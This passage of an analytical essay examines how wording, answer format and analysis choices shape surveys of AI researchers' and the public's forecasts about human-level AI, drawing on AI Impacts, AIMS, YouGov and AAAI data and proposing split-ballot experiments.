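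People who skipped the FAOL question can't explain the gap either. AI Impacts says that at least 90% of the people who saw each of its ordinary questions answered it. If 10% skipped FAOL and all of them would have given an early date, 45% of the group would still have given 70 years or more.

Random assignment shows that something about how the questions were asked produced the gap between the answers about tasks and occupations. It could be the words "task" and "occupation", but the two questions also had different introductions and came after different questions. Grace and colleagues say they don't know what accounts for the gap and suggest several possibilities.

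Researchers asked about FAOL were split in a way that those asked about HLMI were not, though both groups came from the same pool. If they disagreed only about how fast the technology will advance, both groups should have been split in the same way. The FAOL question seems to have added another disagreement, perhaps because people understood it differently.

### Occupations may be more than their tasks

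In the 2016 survey, the people who answered the FAOL question also gave a date for the automation of one occupation, AI researcher. Machines that can do every task should be able to do an AI researcher's job, so this date should be no later than the date for HLMI. The table shows the number of years until a 50% chance, by where respondents studied as undergraduates.

| Milestone | Asia | North America |
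|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 30 | 74 |
| Automation of AI researchers | 109 | 124 |
| FAOL | 104 | 169 |

In both regions, respondents expected the job of AI researcher to be automated at least 50 years after HLMI. Most of the gap was already there for this single job, so the word "all" in "all occupations" can't be the whole explanation. Respondents knew the job firsthand and may have been thinking of parts of it that don't appear on a list of tasks, or they may have overestimated how hard their own work is.

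The regional groups were small, since only 97 people in total answered the FAOL question. The Asian respondents' dates are also impossible if taken literally, because they put the automation of every occupation five years before that of AI researchers. Curve-fitting could have caused this, or some people may have answered only one of the questions.

A split-ballot experiment could compare the words "task" and "occupation" by asking about a single job. Half the respondents would estimate when machines will be able to do every task that truck drivers do, better and more cheaply than the drivers. The other half would estimate when the occupation of truck driver will be fully automatable. If the second group gave much later dates, respondents would be taking "occupation" to include something that "every task" leaves out.

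### Disruption to science

Only the HLMI question includes the assumption that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". Researchers who got the FAOL question could allow for a war or funding collapse that stopped AI research, which would make their predicted dates later.

A rough calculation shows how much disruption they would have to expect. Using the same method as Grace and colleagues, Adamczewski gets these dates from the 2023 data:

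| Probability | HLMI | FAOL |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2031 | 2051 |
| 50% | 2047 | 2110 |
| 80% | 2110 | 2843 |

(The FAOL date of 2110 differs slightly from the published 2116.) Suppose HLMI and FAOL are the same event, and that a disruption stops progress for good. If q is the chance of such a disruption before the milestone, then

chance of FAOL = (1 − q) × chance of HLMI.

By 2110 the chance of HLMI is 80% and the chance of FAOL is 50%, so 1 − q = 0.5 / 0.8 and q is 37.5%. But by 2051 the chance of HLMI is at least 50% and the chance of FAOL is only 20%, so q is at least 60%.

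For a permanent disruption to explain the gap, researchers would have to think it more likely to have happened by 2051 than by 2110, which is impossible. A temporary disruption could fit the numbers better, since science might recover in the meantime. But researchers would still have to think it more likely than not that something will seriously set back their field within three decades. The missing assumption probably explains only part of the gap.

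AI Impacts could easily test this by adding the sentence to the FAOL question for a random half of the people who get it, and removing it from the HLMI question for a random half of those who get the HLMI question.

### Truck drivers, surgeons, salespeople and AI researchers

Before giving a date for FAOL, respondents say when machines will be able to replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They also name an existing occupation they expect to be among the last to become automatable. People who get the HLMI question aren't asked any of this.

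These earlier questions could make the FAOL date later in two ways. Someone who has just said that AI researchers will be hard to replace for a century can't consistently say that every occupation will be automatable in 30 years. Respondents who have just named the hardest occupation they can think of will also have it in mind when the next question asks about all occupations. The HLMI group has to think of hard cases without being asked, and some people may not.

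If this is the explanation, the FAOL answers may be more carefully considered, and 2047 may be too early. But thinking about examples doesn't always improve a forecast, because someone who concentrates on one especially difficult job may overestimate how long it will remain difficult.

The 2016 dates fit this account but don't show that the earlier questions influenced the last one. Across the three regions with published figures, respondents gave 10 to 13 years for truck drivers, 10 to 20 for salespeople, 31 to 46 for surgeons, 80 to 124 for AI researchers and 104 to 169 for all occupations. People would give much the same series if they simply believed these jobs differed in difficulty.

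To find out, AI Impacts could ask a random half of the FAOL group the FAOL question before the questions about particular occupations, and ask a random half of the HLMI group about the occupations first. The second test would be especially useful because it would show whether the widely quoted HLMI date changes once researchers have thought about actual jobs.

### Feasibility, adoption and physical work

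The phrase "full automation of labor" could suggest that machines have taken everyone's job. The question asks when full automation will be possible, but some respondents may instead say when they expect it to happen. Employers would need time to buy the machines, and voters might object, so it could happen decades after it becomes possible. Grace and colleagues think this kind of misreading is possible because of what they saw when testing the questions. AI Impacts explains that testers say aloud what they think each question means.

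The dates for truck drivers count slightly against this explanation. In 2016, 10 to 13 years would have been very little time for haulage companies everywhere to replace their drivers, so respondents were probably thinking about feasibility when they answered that question. They could have stopped thinking about feasibility by the time they reached FAOL.

An experiment could give half the respondents the existing FAOL question and ask the other half when machines will actually be doing all the work in every occupation. If both halves gave similar dates, many people who saw the existing question were probably already thinking about adoption. A third group could see the FAOL definition without the label, to test whether the label affects the answers.

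Grace and colleagues also suggest that "occupations" may make people think of physical work in a way that "tasks" doesn't. An AI researcher might take "every task" to mean everything a computer could be asked to do, and think of physical jobs like plumbing only when the question mentions occupations.

The occupations that respondents named as likely to be among the last provide some evidence against this. Grace and colleagues sorted them into standard job categories, and the five most common in 2023 were:

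- computing and mathematics, with 91 answers
- the sciences, with 77
- healthcare practitioners and technicians, with 56
- management, with 49
- arts, design, entertainment, sports and media, with 39

Some healthcare jobs require a lot of physical skill, but construction and repair work didn't make the top five. If robotics were the main reason for the late FAOL dates, more people should have named plumbers and fewer should have named mathematicians. To test this properly, AI Impacts could add "including physical work" to the HLMI question for a random half of respondents and see whether the HLMI date moved towards the FAOL date.

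None of these experiments would need an unusually large survey. If all 774 people who answered the FAOL question in 2023 had supplied years, and AI Impacts had split them into two groups of 387 with different wordings, it would have had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 10 percentage points in the share giving more than 50 years. The HLMI and FAOL groups differed by at least 35 points on that measure. AI Impacts would therefore probably have detected any explanation that accounted for a third of the difference, but would probably have missed one that accounted for a tenth.

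### Reporting only the HLMI date

Adamczewski found that the HLMI date has been reported far more widely than the FAOL date, even though the 2023 paper gives both in its abstract. PYMNTS, for example, ran the headline *AI Experts Predict Human-Level Intelligence Could Arrive by 2047*. Someone who reads only the headline can't know that other researchers in the same survey, chosen at random, gave a date 69 years later for something that sounds at least as much like human-level ability. Adamczewski's solution is to combine the two sets of answers into a single estimate.

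Omitting the FAOL result matters most when the subject is jobs, because FAOL is the question about occupations. Researchers answering it thought it more likely than not that some occupations would still need people in 2100. Someone choosing a career or planning a pension system could reasonably draw a different conclusion from that answer than from the 2047 estimate.

The choice between tasks and occupations also affects comparisons with the public, such as comparing Public First's respondents with the AI researchers in 2023. The researchers forecast a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) within 24 years, but of full automation of labor (FAOL) within 93 years. Neither milestone matches Public First's wording, so the researchers can be made to look moderately or extremely cautious depending on which one is used.

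*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) gives the dates for both HLMI and FAOL and uses the gap between them as an example of a framing effect, but it wrongly describes HLMI as the ability to do "most human professions at least as well as a typical human". That definition comes from Müller and Bostrom's earlier survey, and Grace and colleagues deliberately made it stricter in 2016. Under the older definition, a later date for FAOL would make sense, because automating all occupations is harder than automating most of them, and doing a job better and more cheaply than people is harder than doing it equally well. The gap is puzzling only because both ESPAI definitions require machines to do everything.

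Grace and colleagues warn that if seemingly unimportant changes to a question can change the answers this much, even the combined answer to any one question may not predict the future accurately. They add that their respondents are AI experts who, as far as the researchers know, have no special skill in forecasting. They still think the forecasts are useful alongside other evidence, such as trends in computer hardware.

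Changes between surveys are less vulnerable to this problem, because AI Impacts has kept the wording almost the same. From 2022 to 2024, both groups' dates moved earlier, HLMI by 18 years and FAOL by 66. From 2016 to 2022, the HLMI date barely changed while the FAOL date moved later, so whether researchers seemed to have become more doubtful depended on which question a reader followed.

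## Asking for a date or for a probability

AI Impacts also randomised how researchers gave their forecasts. In a fixed-years question, respondents see a number of years, such as 20, and give the probability that machines will reach the milestone by then. In a fixed-probabilities question, they see a probability, such as 50%, and give the number of years.

F(t) is a respondent's probability that machines will reach the milestone within t years. It can't fall as t grows, because anything that happens within 20 years also happens within 50. A fixed-years question gives t and asks for F(t), while a fixed-probabilities question gives a probability p and asks for the t at which F(t) = p. Both ask for points on the same curve, so a consistent respondent should produce the same curve either way. A gap between the two forms is therefore a framing effect. The milestone and its definition are identical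 in both forms, so a difference in either can't explain this gap, as it might for the gap between HLMI and FAOL.

Suppose a researcher gives a milestone a 30% chance within 20 years and a 60% chance within 50. An analyst who draws a straight line between the two points gets even odds after

20 + (50 − 30) / (60 − 30) × (50 − 20) = 40 years.

The same researcher might say 25 years if asked directly when the probability will reach 50%. That could still be consistent with the earlier answers, because the straight line was the analyst's assumption. The researcher may expect the probability to rise from 30% at 20 years to 50% at 25 years, then rise more slowly. Any answer between 20 and 50 years fits some rising curve. An answer of 15 years would contradict the 30% estimate, since the probability at 20 years would then have to be at least 50%.

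### What the experiments found

AI Impacts asked each respondent either only for years or only for probabilities at fixed years. In 2023, the combined forecast for HLMI reached 50% after 17 years among researchers asked for years, and after 34 years among those asked for probabilities. Grace and colleagues report that asking for probabilities also produced later dates in the 2016 and 2022 surveys.

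The gap appears in the original answers, without any curve-fitting. Among researchers asked for years, the median for a 50% chance of HLMI was 20 years. About half of them therefore expected at least even odds within 20 years, so a comparable group asked for the probability of HLMI within 20 years should have given a median of about 50%, but the median was 30%.

The table extends the comparison to the other two dates in the HLMI question. The right-hand column is interpolated from the medians Adamczewski reports (5, 20 and 50 years for chances of 10%, 50% and 90%), so only its middle figure is a reported median.

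| Years ahead | Median chance, researchers asked for probabilities | Chance implied by researchers asked for years |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 23% |
| 20 | 30% | 50% |
| 40 | 50% | 77% |

Luck in the random assignment can't explain differences this large. The clearest case is the question about retail salespeople. At least 85% of the researchers asked for years gave a year before 2073 for a 90% chance of automation, so their chance for 2073 should be above 90% if their probabilities kept rising. Among those asked for probabilities, at most half gave more than 90% for 2073. The groups differ by at least 35 percentage points, and with roughly 390 people in each, chance would rarely produce a difference of more than 7 points.

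For FAOL, the two forms can be compared only at a 10% chance, where the gap is smaller. Researchers asked for years gave a median of 40 years for a 10% chance, while those asked for probabilities gave a median of 10% within 50 years.

Zhang and colleagues found an effect in the same direction in 2019. In a regression that controlled for respondents' backgrounds, the fixed-probabilities form had a coefficient of −0.570 (standard error 0.195) on the logarithm of the number of years until a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence. They describe this as making forecasts 57% shorter, but with natural logarithms it makes them 57% as long (e^(−0.570) ≈ 0.57), or 43% shorter. The 95% interval runs from about 17% to 61% shorter, which includes the halving that AI Impacts found in 2023.

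The coefficient is 2.9 standard errors from zero, which would normally count as significant. But Zhang and colleagues tested many variables and warn that none of their significant results would remain so after Holm's correction, which sets a stricter threshold because running more tests makes chance findings more likely. Chance is a less likely explanation for this result than for their others, because the 2016 survey had already found the same effect.

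### Which form is more accurate

Grace and colleagues say they don't know whether either form is more accurate, and they give both equal weight. Zhang and colleagues leave the question to future research.

Their data don't show that researchers' dates were generally too late or too early. Taken together, the forecasts researchers gave in 2016 implied that machines would reach about four of the survey's milestones by January 2022. They reached two, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Some milestones did come early. The researchers gave even odds that AI would beat a human benchmark on Atari games by late 2033, and a DeepMind program did it by March 2020. They gave even odds that AI would beat top players at a form of poker by mid-2021, and a program did so in July 2019. These two cases alone aren't good evidence for the question form that produces earlier dates, because anyone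 who looks only at milestones machines have already reached will tend to find the ones that came early.

A fair test would score the two forms separately on the same set of milestones, including those that machines fail to reach. Giving both forms to the same people would also help, since AI Impacts' design can show that groups differ but not that any individual is inconsistent. Zhu, Petrov and colleagues (2024), in *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts*, gave both forms to 1,147 people recruited online. Participants forecast various quantities over a series of surveys, and answered two sets of questions in the first survey and again in the fifth with the format reversed. A version for AI timelines would have to allow for people changing their minds between surveys or remembering their first answers.

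### Possible causes

Neither AI Impacts nor Zhang and colleagues varied anything that would distinguish between the possible causes of the effect. The explanations below are untested, though the answers provide some indirect evidence.

**The named years may act as anchors**, numbers that pull people's estimates towards them. Researchers who see 10, 20 and 50 years may take these as the sensible range for the milestone and spread their probabilities so that much of the change happens towards the end. Those asked for years see no dates and can start from next year. To test this, AI Impacts could show some respondents 5, 10 and 20 years and others 20, 50 and 100, then compare their answers for 20 years. The HLMI question uses 40 years where the others use 50, but this doesn't provide a test because everyone who got the question in this form saw 40. The difference comes from a mistake in the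 first survey that AI Impacts kept for consistency.

**People may round to familiar numbers.** The median answers are all round numbers, in both years and probabilities. Someone whose best guess is 23 years may write 20, and someone whose best guess is 42% may write 40% or 50%. Rounding could exaggerate a gap between the two question formats, but it could create one only if people rounded more in one direction than the other, and they can round up as easily as down.

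**People may be reluctant to give high probabilities.** A fixed-probabilities question states the 90% and asks for a year, while a fixed-years question requires respondents to come up with the 90% themselves. The HLMI gap fits this explanation, since it grows from 13 points at 10 years to 27 points at 40 years. The answers about retail salespeople count against it, because more than a quarter of those asked for probabilities gave 100% for 2073. If people are reluctant, it may be mainly for milestones that sound extreme.

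Some respondents may also have misread the fixed-years question. It asks for the chance that something happens by each date, so the answers should never decrease, but 196 participants in 2023 gave at least one set of decreasing probabilities. Seven of them also gave probabilities that added up to 100%, as though they were dividing 100% between three periods. AI Impacts removed such answers, but its check would have missed anyone who made the same mistake with rising numbers. For example, someone who divided 100% into 20%, 30% and 50% would mean that the milestone is 50% likely by the second date and certain by the third. The analysts would read the same numbers as 30% by the second date and 50% by the third, and record a much later forecast.

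Clearer instructions might reduce the difference between the two forms. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), a survey of AI researchers and the public about whether AI will have experiences, also gave each respondent one form or the other. Before the fixed-years questions, it explained that the answer was the likelihood of an event "having happened by a certain year", and what 0%, 50% and 100% meant. A pollster could show this explanation to a random half of the people who get the fixed-years form. If their dates were earlier than the other half's, misreading would be part of the cause of the difference.

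### Turning three answers into one forecast

Analysts have to fit a curve to each person's three answers before they can combine the two question forms, and how they fit it could in principle affect the results as much as the question form does. Adamczewski tested several ways of fitting the curves on the 2023 data.

AI Impacts fits a gamma curve to each person's answers. Two numbers determine the curve's shape, so it can pass exactly through two points but usually not three. AI Impacts picks the curve with the smallest squared errors in probability, and when the fit is poor, that curve tends to match two points and miss the third. One respondent gave a milestone a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave it 99.98%, multiplying the odds by 777. Adamczewski judged more than 15% of the fits extremely poor. He replaced them with flexible curves that pass through all three points,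 but the combined forecast hardly changed, which may be because most of the original fits were acceptable.

Next, he pooled the curves by taking the median probability for each year instead of the average. If five researchers give 0%, 0%, 10%, 60% and 100% for some year, the average is 34% and the median is 10%. In every case he examined, the median was lower than the average for early years and higher for late years, which made the forecast look more certain. He said he had "very low" confidence that this was an improvement, and chose the median partly because it gives the same result whether an analyst pools probabilities or years.

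He also pooled the HLMI and FAOL answers so that readers would have one headline number instead of two. Of seven works he found that reported either date, six gave only the HLMI date. More people had answered about HLMI, so he resampled the FAOL answers to give the two questions equal weight.

With all three changes, the median curve gives a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. The range of 2048 to 2103 comes from this one combined forecast, and individual experts' opinions vary much more widely. For 2048 alone, the middle half of the curves ran from a 1% chance to a 60% chance.

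Combining HLMI and FAOL can't by itself explain the end of that range. AI Impacts' method gives HLMI an 80% chance by 2110 and FAOL a 50% chance, so an equal average of the two would be

(80% + 50%) / 2 = 65%.

The average would reach 80% some time after 2110, but Adamczewski's combined forecast reaches it in 2103, before either milestone does under the original method. The flexible curves make little difference, so the earlier date must come from the switch to the median. The range's apparent certainty comes largely from using the median, which is the choice Adamczewski trusts least.

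The effects on the date for even odds are easier to compare with that of the question form:

| Change | Effect on the 50% date in 2023 |
|---|---|
| Asking about HLMI with fixed years instead of fixed probabilities | 17 years later |
| Asking about FAOL instead of HLMI | 63 years later in Adamczewski's analysis |
| Combining HLMI and FAOL, along with his other changes | 26 years later than HLMI alone, 37 years earlier than FAOL alone |
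| Taking the median instead of the average, for each milestone separately | Little change |
| Using flexible curves instead of gamma curves | Little change |

Zhang and colleagues also found that average and median methods gave similar 50% dates for their 2019 data, though their median method produced a steeper curve. So how AI Impacts asked the question affected the 50% date more than how analysts processed the answers, unless the analysts merged the two milestones.

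Whether to merge the HLMI and FAOL answers is debatable. Adamczewski points out that AI Impacts already combines fixed-years and fixed-probabilities answers without objection, even though those also disagree. But those two forms ask for the same information about the same milestone, and HLMI and FAOL may be different milestones. If automating every occupation requires more than automating every task, the merged estimate of 2073 answers neither question. Adamczewski concedes that "purists" might call expert opinion undefined or unstable instead of saying that experts disagree, since some of the spread in the answers comes from the questions.

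### Percentages and odds

The form of a number can affect answers far more when the probability is tiny. For a 2022 project on existential risks, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 912 college graduates for the probability of human extinction by 2100. Their median was 5%, compared with 6% for experts and 1% for superforecasters in *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*.

The institute then surveyed people from the same sample again, this time asking them to fill in X in a "1-in-X" chance. It also showed them examples, such as a 1 in 2 chance that a coin lands tails, a 1 in 300,000 chance of dying from lightning and a 1 in 10 million chance that a newborn becomes a US president. The median fell to 1 in 15 million. Since 5% is 1 in 20, the answers differ by a factor of

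15,000,000 / 20 = 750,000.

For extinction caused by AI, the median fell from 2% to 1 in 30 million, a factor of 600,000.

*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) cites the factor of 750,000 as proof that wording can bias answers enormously. The arithmetic is right, but the institute changed both the format and the examples, and asked the same people twice instead of comparing random groups. The examples may have accounted for most of the difference. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, told Rodriguez and Harris (2024), in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, that when his team removed the least likely examples, several people chose the lowest number still on the list. The institute could separate the two effects by randomly assigning people to percentages or odds and showing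 the examples to only half of each group.

The answer format probably has some effect by itself. According to *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023), people generally perceive "1 in 20" as a greater risk than "5%". Someone who wants to convey a given level of worry might therefore choose a smaller probability when answering in odds. This effect is in the same direction as the institute's result, but nothing suggests that it could account for a factor of 750,000.

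Very small probabilities are hard to express in whole percentages. A person who thinks extinction is conceivable but extremely unlikely has to choose between 0% and 1%. Odds allow anything from 1 in 100 to 1 in a billion, but most people have no experience to help them choose. Karger gives the example of Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission. When asked about the chance that AI would cause human extinction, she said she was an optimist and put it at perhaps 15%. Avital Morris, writing with the institute, adds that people tend to ignore very unlikely events until someone asks about them, and then to overestimate them. In reply to the criticism, one of the institute's researchers called the result a problem of measuring low probabilities, separate from the broader effects of phrasing.

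The factor of 750,000 also depends on comparing the answers by ratio. In percentage points, 5% and 1 in 15 million are about 5 points apart, a quarter of the gap between the two groups' estimates of the chance of HLMI within 20 years. For extinction, the ratio is the relevant comparison, since a government might spend heavily to avert a 5% risk and nothing to avert a risk of 1 in 15 million. A forecast of when AGI becomes more likely than not depends on probabilities near the middle of the scale, where a difference of a few points matters and ratios are much smaller.

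Tiny probabilities do appear in the AI surveys. The median researcher gave FAOL a 0% chance within 10 years, which could mean impossible or a chance of 1 in 1,000. AI Impacts averages the probabilities, so such differences barely affect its result. If one researcher gives 1% and another 10%, the average is 5.5%, and if the first gives 0.1% instead, it is 5.05%. With another standard method, the geometric mean of the odds, the result would drop from 3.2% to 1.0%. Adamczewski couldn't use that method on the survey, because a single answer of exactly 0% can reduce the group's forecast to zero.

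## Asking about AI in general or about a named system

A poll question also has to specify which machines it is about. "Does AGI exist?" covers every machine, including any that respondents have never heard of, while "Is ChatGPT an AGI?" covers only one. Someone who thinks that ChatGPT is not an AGI, but that a laboratory somewhere has built one, should answer yes to the first question and no to the second.

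In 2023 the AIMS researchers asked US adults about "any robots/AIs that currently exist", about "current large language models" (the kind of software behind chatbots) and about ChatGPT. The wording is in the Sentience Institute's *AIMS Survey Supplement 2023*. YouGov regularly asks the British public about "most robots". These four subjects set different conditions for a yes:

| Subject | Example | What has to qualify |
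|---|---|---|
| Any existing AI | "any robots/AIs that currently exist" | At least one system |
| Most systems | "most robots" | More than half of them |
| A class of systems | "current large language models" | Unclear |
| A named product | "ChatGPT" | That product |

It is unclear when a claim about a class is true, because a plural doesn't specify how many members the claim must fit. "Birds lay eggs" sounds true although male birds don't, but "birds are female" sounds false although about half of them are. A respondent who thinks only the best language model can reason could justifiably agree or disagree that "large language models can reason".

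### Why "any" should get the most agreement

If ChatGPT or most AI systems qualify as AGI, then at least one existing AI does. So if respondents are consistent, the share who say yes about "any AI" can't be lower than the share who say yes about "most AI" or about a named system such as ChatGPT. Either of the last two shares could be higher than the other, because a person can think that ChatGPT qualifies but most AI systems don't, or the reverse.

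The gap between "any" and a named system can be large even among people who have no better system in mind. Suppose a respondent gives each of 15 systems a 5% chance of qualifying and treats the 15 as independent. The chance that at least one qualifies is

1 − 0.95¹⁵ ≈ 54%.

A respondent might think that each of 15 AI systems is unlikely to be generally intelligent, but that at least one of them probably is. This person should say no when asked about each system by name and yes when asked about "any" AI. Real systems resemble one another, so their chances aren't independent, and the effect would be smaller than if they were. Still, answers about "any AI" depend partly on how many systems respondents imagine there are.

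Naming a system also changes what people think about before they answer. Someone who recently caught ChatGPT inventing a court case will probably remember it if a pollster mentions ChatGPT, but may not if the pollster mentions only AI. People who have never heard of the product can only guess. The AIMS supplement asked respondents whether they had heard of ChatGPT, GPT-4, Claude and several other names, so an analyst can check whether people who recognise a product judge it differently. Like Public First, it included made-up names, such as Talos Systems.

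Naming a system can also bring in respondents' opinions of its maker. Only 23% of US adults trusted AI companies to put safety over profits, according to the Sentience Institute, whose question gave OpenAI and GPT-4 as examples. A respondent who distrusts OpenAI might refuse to call ChatGPT an AGI because that sounds like the company's advertising. Another might say yes because they fear a powerful machine in the hands of a company they distrust. When YouGov compared AI with named politicians, supporters of each party were partly judging the politicians, and a product with a famous owner could divide people in a similar way.

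### Any AI and ChatGPT

The AIMS questions about sentience come closest to testing whether people answer differently about "any" AI than about a named product. The researchers defined sentience as "the capacity to have positive and negative experiences, such as happiness and suffering". They asked whether any robots/AIs that existed in 2023 were sentient, and whether ChatGPT was.

About a fifth of US adults said that some existing AI was sentient, while 10% said that ChatGPT was. *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2024) gives the first figure as 18.8% and the Sentience Institute's summary gives it as 20%, perhaps because they draw on different waves of the survey.

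The same 1,099 people answered both questions in the supplement, so their answers can be compared within one sample. But the summary covers three samples and doesn't identify which produced the 20%, so the two published percentages may come from different people. Chance can't explain the gap in either case. It would rarely produce a difference of more than about 3 points between the supplement and the main 2023 sample of 1,169 people.

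The direction of the gap is logically consistent. If everyone answered consistently, about half of those who believed in a sentient AI either had another system in mind or weren't sure about ChatGPT. They could have had other systems in mind because a Google engineer, Blake Lemoine, had suggested in 2022 that current AIs might be sentient, and the survey's list of names included Sophia, a robot with a human-like face. The survey also defined robots/AIs as including "virtual copies of human brains", and anyone who took that to mean such copies already existed would have had an obvious reason to say yes.

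But the totals would look the same if many people had contradicted themselves. Anyone who says that ChatGPT is sentient and that no existing AI is sentient has either misread a question or answered carelessly. Counting these people in the published data would show how consistently respondents who call one system sentient also say that at least one existing AI is sentient.

The two-to-one ratio for sentience can't be carried over to AGI, because a machine might draft contracts well and feel nothing. The ratio for AGI might well be smaller. Someone thinking about feelings can readily think of a robot with a face as an alternative to ChatGPT, but in 2023 few people could have named an AI with broader abilities than ChatGPT. But people who suspect companies of hiding their best systems would have the same reason to say yes to "any" when asked about sentience or AGI.

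A split-ballot experiment could measure how much answers about AGI change when the question names a system instead of asking about AI in general. If the true figures were 20% for any AI and 10% for ChatGPT, about 200 people in each group would be enough to detect the difference four times out of five. If they were 20% and 15%, the experiment would need about 900 in each.

### Robots/AIs and language models

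Anthis and colleagues also report how far people thought machines could think analytically. The average rating was 67.1 for robots/AIs in the main 2023 survey and 57.7 for large language models in the supplement, so the comparison is between different samples.

The 9.4-point gap is too large to be due to chance, since samples of this size would rarely differ by more than about 4 points by luck, even with the widest possible spread of answers on the scale from 0 to 100. But besides the subject of the question, the surveys differed in two other ways, either of which could have affected the ratings. The main survey framed many of its questions around the moral treatment of sentient AIs, while the supplement concentrated on risk and safety. The supplement also extended the list of mental capacities to 14, so respondents rated analytic thinking alongside items such as "seeking power".

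If the subject of the question did cause the gap, the higher rating for robots/AIs suggests that people were thinking of impressive examples. Robots/AIs include language models, so someone rating the best robot or AI should rate it at least as highly as language models, while someone rating a typical one could rate it lower if they had a robot vacuum cleaner in mind. Alternatively, people may have been thinking of computers in general, which have always been good at calculation, whereas ChatGPT was known in 2023 for getting sums wrong.

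A pollster who replaced "AI" with "large language models" in a question about AGI might therefore get fewer positive answers, even though language models were the most general AI available to the public. The supplement's question was also partly about a named product, because it described these models as "like ChatGPT".

### "Most robots"

YouGov's tracking question begins "Which ONE, if any, of the following statements do you MOST agree with?" YouGov asks it twice a year of between 1,968 and 2,022 British adults, according to its *How intelligent Brits think robots are*. The American version, in YouGov's *Robot intelligence*, begins the same way and has about half as many respondents. Our World in Data's *Robots smarter than humans now* (2026) lists the American answer options. The first is "Most robots have already developed higher levels of intelligence than humans". The others are that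 robots will be able to do so in the future, that they never will, "None of these" and "Don't know".

Two British results are available for comparison, one from an older YouGov article and the other, for October 2023, from TruePublica's *How intelligent do Brits think robots are* (2023).

| Robots' intelligence | Older poll | October 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Already higher than humans' | 21% | at most about 13% |
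| Will be higher in the future | 38% | 50% |
| Never | 20% | 19% |

The 13% is the remainder after subtracting the three shares that TruePublica gives, including 18% who didn't know. If the British question has the same answers as the American one, that remainder includes both "most robots already" and "none of these", so the share who chose "already" may be much lower than 13%.

The share of Britons who thought that robots had overtaken people appears to have fallen by at least 8 points over a period that included the launch of ChatGPT. That would be surprising, but the two questions may have been worded differently. The older article reports people saying that robots "have already overtaken us", without the word "most". If the older question was about robots in general and the tracker's is about most robots, the wording could explain the fall. Two polls can't settle this, so they are a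 poor basis for saying that Britons became less impressed by machines.

The word "most" makes the first answer hard to accept even for someone who thinks very highly of AI, because a hundred brilliant machines aren't enough if there are millions of simple ones. The word "robots" makes it harder still, because of what people count as robots. In the older poll, 61% of Britons included driverless cars and automated vacuum cleaners, 49% included machines that provide companionship, such as Alexa or Siri, and 22% included self-checkout machines and cash machines. Someone who believes that a chatbot is cleverer than any human should still reject the claim about most robots if they count vacuum cleaners as robots, or if they don't count a chatbot as one.

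People who think some robots have already overtaken humans have no statement that matches their view. The second and third statements refer to "robots", without "most". These people would probably choose "in the future" as the closest fit, so the 50% who chose it in October 2023 may include some of them.

A comparison with Public First's 2023 poll points the same way. In that poll, 21% of British adults thought that human-level AI already existed, at least 8 points more than the share who chose YouGov's first answer that October. YouGov's statement is stricter because it requires most robots to be more intelligent than people, while Public First's requires only that some AI be equally intelligent. But the two companies also used different samples and answer options, so we can't tell how much each difference contributed to the gap.

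Chart titles can leave out the quantifier in a survey question. Our World in Data titles the American series "Robots smarter than humans now", so a reader who sees only the title could think the figures show how many people believe that at least some robots are smarter.

### "Current AI approaches"

A poll question can also ask about a method. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, published its presidential panel's report on the future of AI research in March 2025 (AAAI, 2025). According to *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*, the panel's 24 researchers accompanied the report with a survey of 475 people, of whom 67% worked in universities and 19% in companies. The Decoder adds that 53% were from North America. When asked how likely it was that scaling up "current AI approaches" would yield AGI, 76% of respondents said "unlikely" or "very unlikely".

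The question was about a route to AGI, so the answers don't show whether respondents thought AGI was near. A researcher who expects a new idea to produce AGI within three years should answer "unlikely", while one who expects today's methods to produce it in 40 years, using larger computers, should answer "likely". If these answers were read as forecasts of AGI, the first researcher would seem more pessimistic despite expecting it 37 years sooner.

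The 76% is the share of people who chose one of two phrases, not a probability. A person who thinks scaling has a 25% chance of working could choose "unlikely", and so could a person who gives it 2%.

The Decoder's headline, *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, narrowed the subject to language models, whereas "current AI approaches" covers every method in use. The narrower claim still follows, because respondents who thought that scaling up all current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI should, to be consistent, have been at least as sceptical about scaling up language models alone. The reverse would not follow, because someone who thinks language models won't lead to AGI may have high hopes for another existing method. Some respondents may also have treated the two phrases as meaning the same thing.

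The word "current" causes a different problem, because respondents have to decide for themselves what counts as a current approach. According to The Decoder, the panel's researchers thought that existing systems struggled with long-term planning, couldn't learn continuously and lacked a structured memory for events. If a company added such a memory to a language model and then made the model much larger, some respondents might consider that a scaled-up current approach, while others might consider it a new one. "Current" will also refer to different methods each time somebody repeats the question.

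### "AI", "algorithm" or "computer program"

Pollsters can use different terms for the same machine. In *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!*, Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues (2022) tested ten terms on 397 people recruited online, 78% of them from the UK. Each person saw one randomly chosen term, such as "artificial intelligence", "algorithm", "robot" or "sophisticated statistical model", with no description of what the system did.

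People noticed the term, as only 6 of the original 417 participants had to be excluded because they couldn't recall which one they had seen. The term also changed how they rated the system. "Artificial intelligence" seemed more human-like than most of the alternatives, especially "computer" and "computer program". It also seemed more competent than "machine learning", even though developers build most modern AI with machine learning. Differences between terms accounted for 44% of the variation in how familiar the system seemed, 18% in how competent it seemed and 14% in how human-like it seemed.

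Langer and colleagues then asked whether the system would do better or worse than a human at 13 tasks, from predicting the weather to diagnosing mental illness. Here the term made no significant difference. On a five-point scale, the estimates for the other nine terms were all within 0.14 points of the one for "artificial intelligence", while the easiest and hardest tasks differed by about 1.8 points. About 40 people saw each term, so the study could have missed an effect of up to 0.4 points, but the choice of task mattered much more.

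Langer and colleagues suggest that comparing a system with a human leads people to treat every term as "not a human". If so, "AI", "computer program" and "robot" might be more interchangeable in questions about human-level ability than in other questions. This may not apply to questions about "general intelligence", which is vaguer than the 13 specific tasks. When a question leaves people to form an overall impression, their answers may depend on the term, as the competence ratings did.

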